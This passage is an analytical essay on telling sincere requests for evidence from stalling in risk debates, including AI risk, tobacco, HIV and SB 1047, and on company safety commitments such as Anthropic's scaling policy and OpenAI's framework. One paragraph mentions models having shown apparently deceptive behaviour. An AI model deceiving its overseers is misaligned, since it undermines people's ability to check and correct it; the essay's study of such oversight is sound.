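This is a reason to give less weight to the sceptics' forecasts of AI capabilities. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions the institute could check, and more accurate forecasters did not have systematically different views on extinction. Superforecasters have also changed their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, put their median date for AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time at 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

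### Testimony and argument

How much a speaker's interest should matter depends on whether the speaker offers testimony or an argument. Listeners who accept testimony believe it because of who is speaking, whereas an argument gives reasons that they, or someone they trust, can check.

The researcher Geoffrey Hinton says that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", though he adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. This is testimony, and listeners who have only someone's word should ask whether that person would have said the same thing if it were false. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invites people to be suspicious of her words because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates like Hinton's,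 but write in *AI as Normal Technology* that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026) is sceptical of both the people who warn about AI and the claims they make. He writes that AI leaders are not authorities who deserve deference by default, which is a fair point about testimony, but he adds that "some people are just crazy", which readers cannot check. He also argues that a rogue AI would struggle to wipe out the banks' records, because most large financial institutions keep backups disconnected from any network. A security engineer could investigate that without knowing who pays Sharp, and if it is true, anyone who predicts such an attack needs to explain how the AI would reach the backups.

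A claim can be partly argument and partly testimony. In November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying the evidence could help competitors, which may well be true. Outsiders can examine the remaining reasoning, but for the missing data they have to trust Anthropic, which is selling shares whose value depends partly on its rapid progress, and METR, which needs Anthropic's permission to return.

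## The proposed tests applied to the same cases

Because a test that looks for interests flags people on both sides of the AI dispute, it is easier to watch how people behave in the debate, which takes no guess about their motives. Four questions are useful:

- Has the critic said what evidence would change their conclusion, and when it could arrive?
- Do they hold claims they like to the same standard?
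- Do they go on asking for evidence only when the answer so far is unwelcome?
- Do they support gathering that evidence, and cheap protection in the meantime?

### Judging conduct

A request for more evidence has to be specific. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted strong evidence before any highly committal AI policy and set four milestones: a list of the ways AI could do harm, research on how much AI adds to each danger, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues call these "unworkably vague" and note that an existing catalogue, the AI Risk Repository, arguably met the first milestone before it was proposed. If nobody can tell when a request for evidence has been met, the delay can continue indefinitely, even if the person asking is sincere.

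Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) illustrates the double standard with an imagined Science Czar who reviews research on the minimum wage. Economists find a benefit that meets the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance, but the Czar asks for 1 per cent. When they meet that five years later, he objects that they have shown only a correlation and asks for a randomised trial. Governments split their countries in half for ten years, and the benefit is still there. The Czar then worries that other teams ran the same trial and never published. Alexander sympathises with all of these objections. But when somebody reports that six restaurants in Ohio did slightly worse, a difference that chance could easily explain, the Czar declares the question settled against the minimum wage.

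Anyone who watched only the first fifteen years would have seen a careful scientist. The Czar's fault appears when he evaluates a claim he likes. Alexander does not object to people who criticize everyone's statistics. The comparison is fairest when the claims are about equally surprising and would do about equal harm if wrong.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, used the term motivated continuation for continuing to search because one dislikes the answer so far. Motivated stopping is the opposite, ending the search once the answer is comfortable. The motives are hidden, but the behaviour is often visible. A person avoiding an unwelcome conclusion may ask for slow, expensive studies, while a person protecting a welcome one may not collect evidence that is quick and cheap to get. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker and a consultant to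 tobacco firms, who suggested that a gene might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. His hypothesis was possible and deserved investigation, but it was no reason to set aside the evidence that doctors already had.

The question about cheap protection comes from calculating whether a study is worth waiting for. An interim measure can make the wait worthwhile, so a critic who sincerely wants the study has a reason to support the measure.

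### Promises made before the evidence arrives

An if-then commitment settles in advance what evidence would matter and what people will do when it appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or regulator first names a tripwire, in this case a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer promises to release a model with this ability only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and to store the model only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't meet these conditions, it must not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development as the tripwire gets close.

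People can accept such a promise whether they think the ability is imminent or think it will never appear. The first group expects protection soon, and the second expects to pay for little more than testing.

The testing is difficult, however. Ideally, researchers would ask novices to make a weapon, give only some of them the AI model, and compare the results, but nobody can do that safely. They could substitute a harmless microbe, but such experiments are slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model easier questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is probably not a competent adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it is one.

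Anthropic ran into this problem. It had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic by then, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) adds that more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

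In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful ones, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements by itself. Karnofsky also said that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very costly pause, so he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

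In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. A footnote in the old policy had also allowed weaker safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, but they came to think that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and objected that a promise the company can change at any time is no commitment. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The footnote weakens that charge, but employees who described the promise as binding gave people good reason to rely on it.

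OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development, not only before release, if a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model that might be able to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Eleven days later, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in frontier training. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in the same month that it acted on it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

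Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's decision is some evidence against him, though OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* makes clear that the company also had the Hugging Face break-in to consider. In November Anthropic, which no longer promised to pause, postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by January.

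Both companies acted on their thresholds when they could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. An if-then commitment needs a rule like this for unclear results. Without one, the people who made the commitment can argue indefinitely about whether the condition has been met.

### Five cases

The table applies these questions, and three of the tests others have proposed, to five disputes. The six questions on intent were written for climate policy, so "climate action" here means whatever protection people were debating. Biddle and Leuschner reached their own verdict on the hockey-stick critics, as Miller did on the HIV dissent. Most of the other verdicts apply a test to a case its authors did not consider.

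| Case | Six questions on intent | Biddle and Leuschner | Miller | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies after 1954 | Stalling highly likely | Harmful | Inappropriate | Fails |
| HIV dissent in South Africa | Stalling more likely | No verdict | Inappropriate | Fails |
| Hockey-stick critics | Stalling unlikely | Harmful | Probably acceptable | Mostly passes |
| Early reassurance over COVID-19 | Depends on the speaker | No verdict | Hard to apply | Fails |
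| Opponents of SB 1047 | Depends on the speaker | No verdict | Disputed | Mixed |

**Tobacco.** The tobacco companies fail all four tests, but this is weak evidence that the tests work, because the tobacco case shaped much of the thinking behind them. The verdict also depends on hindsight. In January 1954 a reader could see that the companies had money at stake and were using professional publicists, but they did not yet have a long record of denial, and their promise to pay for research counted in their favour. A reporter could have asked what result would make them accept that cigarettes cause cancer. After the Surgeon General's report of 1964, calls for more proof were much easier to recognise as motivated continuation.

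Mbeki's government opposed HIV treatment in practice for years, spoke from a professional platform and left people unsure whether patients needed the drugs, so the answer to four of the questions about intent is yes. But those answers don't show whether the government wanted to mislead people or to protect them from drugs that Mbeki may have thought were poisonous. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions can't be used to settle the case, because the dissent hurt an industry. The dissent fails Miller's fairness requirement only if the doctors were right about the risks.

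The questions about conduct avoid some of this difficulty. Mbeki treated the known side effects of AZT as decisive and gave a tiny group of dissidents half the seats on his panel, although their theory had far less evidence behind it than the treatment did. We can see the double standard without knowing his motives. The question about cheap protection depends more on a person's beliefs about the drug than it seems to, since someone who thinks it is toxic won't regard it as protection even if it is free. But a sincere doubter could have let willing provinces offer treatment and compared the results. Instead, the government obstructed a large grant to KwaZulu-Natal.

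**The hockey stick.** Biddle and Leuschner's verdict on McIntyre and McKitrick is harsher than the others, partly because they were confident that the critics had broken a standard in a field that hadn't agreed on its methods. Their verdict also depends on which hypothesis the critics were rejecting. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis that people are warming the planet could be disastrous. But the critics' papers attacked a reconstruction of past temperatures, which was not the main evidence for human-caused warming. Wrongly rejecting the claim that recent decades were the warmest in a thousand years would do much less harm. An observer can therefore change the result by wording the hypothesis differently, and Miller's requirement of fairness has the same weakness.

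On conduct, the critics named a specific error that others could check, and they asked for data, which is usually easy to provide. They also objected to the same tree samples when other reconstructions used them. Their papers don't show whether they would have been as strict with a graph they liked. The congressman who demanded the scientists' funding records would do worse on this test, and observers should judge him separately.

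**COVID-19.** Trump's private remarks about the virus contradicted his public ones. This is strong evidence of intent, but it wasn't available to the public in February 2020. Johnson's cheerful handshaking is consistent with a belief that there was little danger. The two philosophical tests are designed for scientific dissent, and neither leader offered any research to assess. Both still do badly on conduct, because neither said what would make him stop reassuring the public, and Johnson's remark undercut a precaution that would have taken almost no effort. Chris Whitty's argument for delaying restrictions was better because others could check whether people would tire of them, but hundreds of scientists had to ask the government for the evidence.

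**SB 1047.** Asking about intent divides the bill's opponents by employer. Casado's firm, for example, invests in AI. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen scholars who called for a high standard of evidence had company ties that their article didn't list, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't name them. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the scholars' argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

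Biddle and Leuschner's conditions don't decide this case because the field had few settled standards to break. Miller's requirement of political legitimacy could count against the industry's heavy lobbying. Lofgren's position fails his requirement of a workable threshold if she would accept only past casualties as evidence, but not if she would also accept a convincing test or forecast.

The conduct test distinguishes the opponents by what they did next. Newsom's veto postponed some inexpensive reporting duties for about a year, but he commissioned a study and then signed SB 53. The scholars gave vague milestones but later recommended specific ways to produce evidence. An observer in September 2024 couldn't have known about these later actions, so a fair verdict then would have been to wait and see.

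### Asking the same of people who give warnings

People who warn of a catastrophe should say what would lower their estimate of the danger. If seeing something would raise that estimate, not seeing it has to lower the estimate, at least slightly.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. They think there is an 80 per cent chance of a serious incident within three years if the danger is real, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. If the incident happens, their estimate should rise to

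(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40 per cent.

If three years pass without one, it should fall to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 7 per cent.

Someone who raised their estimate of catastrophic risk after the break-in at Hugging Face should be able to say how far a year without such incidents would have lowered it. Sceptics likewise can't treat every quiet year as reassuring while dismissing every incident as irrelevant.

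Experiments can also help. If novices with an AI model do no better at a harmless version of weapons work than novices without one, people who warned about that model should worry less about it. They can fairly reply that the next model may be more capable, but if they give that reply after every experiment, they are doing what the Science Czar did.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as if they had set tripwires in 2020. One tripwire would have been AI showing what looks like deceptive behaviour. Models have since shown it, so the essay calls for a pause. This usefully reminds readers that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. But nobody had to agree to these tripwires in 2020, and someone choosing them now can pick ones that models have already crossed. A fair version would also list the dangers people expected by now that have not appeared.

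People who give warnings can also support measures that reduce the harm of a false alarm, for example by agreeing that a restriction will expire on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Doubters who support cheap protection and warners who support an expiry date both give up something if they turn out to be wrong.

### How to pass without meaning it

A critic who knows these questions can prepare answers to them, for example by naming a threshold that only the disaster itself could meet. Another way is to ask for a study, find a real flaw in it and ask for a better one, as the Science Czar did for fifteen years. The tobacco companies supported research generously, so they could have passed any test based only on whether they funded it. A person giving a warning can also cheat, by choosing a sign so common that it is sure to appear.

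Companies can also keep part of a promise and present it as the whole. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November, it signed agreements giving four respected groups some of the resources its own researchers use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the pledge.

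A request for evidence is harder to game if the critic has to complete a sentence such as "If this study hasn't shown X by next June, I will support Y." This sets a date and a default, so an inconclusive study no longer extends the wait automatically. Someone other than the critic should judge the result. OpenAI has a safety group that recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. Publishing old versions of a commitment also helps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of changes going back to 2023, so readers can check whether a threshold changed just as a model approached it.

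A changed threshold doesn't prove cheating, because a company may have learned something since setting it. Karnofsky complains that some critics treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable, and he fears that this makes people reluctant to admit mistakes. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that a company which can never revise a bad rule will learn to write only vague ones. The test is whether the company explains the change before the rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic explained its change before reaching the higher thresholds, though its leaders thought models might well reach them within two years.

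### The cost of a wrong accusation

Calling an honest critic a staller may silence that critic and others who were considering speaking. Suppose ten people have honest doubts about a warning, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious error in it. If all ten speak, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds the error is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

If an accusation against one critic persuades five to keep quiet, the chance that someone reports the error falls to 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many critics keep quiet because of such accusations. But the loss would be hard to notice, because an unreported error looks the same as no error.

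An observer could mistake legitimate scrutiny for delay, or the reverse. Someone looking for stallers could have misjudged the committee member who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine in 1976, or the women who thought doctors were playing down the side effects of ovary removal.

Miller agrees with de Melo-Martín and Intemann that even a correct test may not justify targeting the dissenters it identifies. He thinks it may be better to address the causes of bad dissent, when possible, and to use a test mainly to decide which scientists to rely on.

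The questions about conduct have an advantage here because people can ask them without accusing anyone. An honest critic accused of stalling can only deny it, which proves nothing. If someone instead asks what would change the critic's mind, the critic can answer in a sentence and the discussion can continue.
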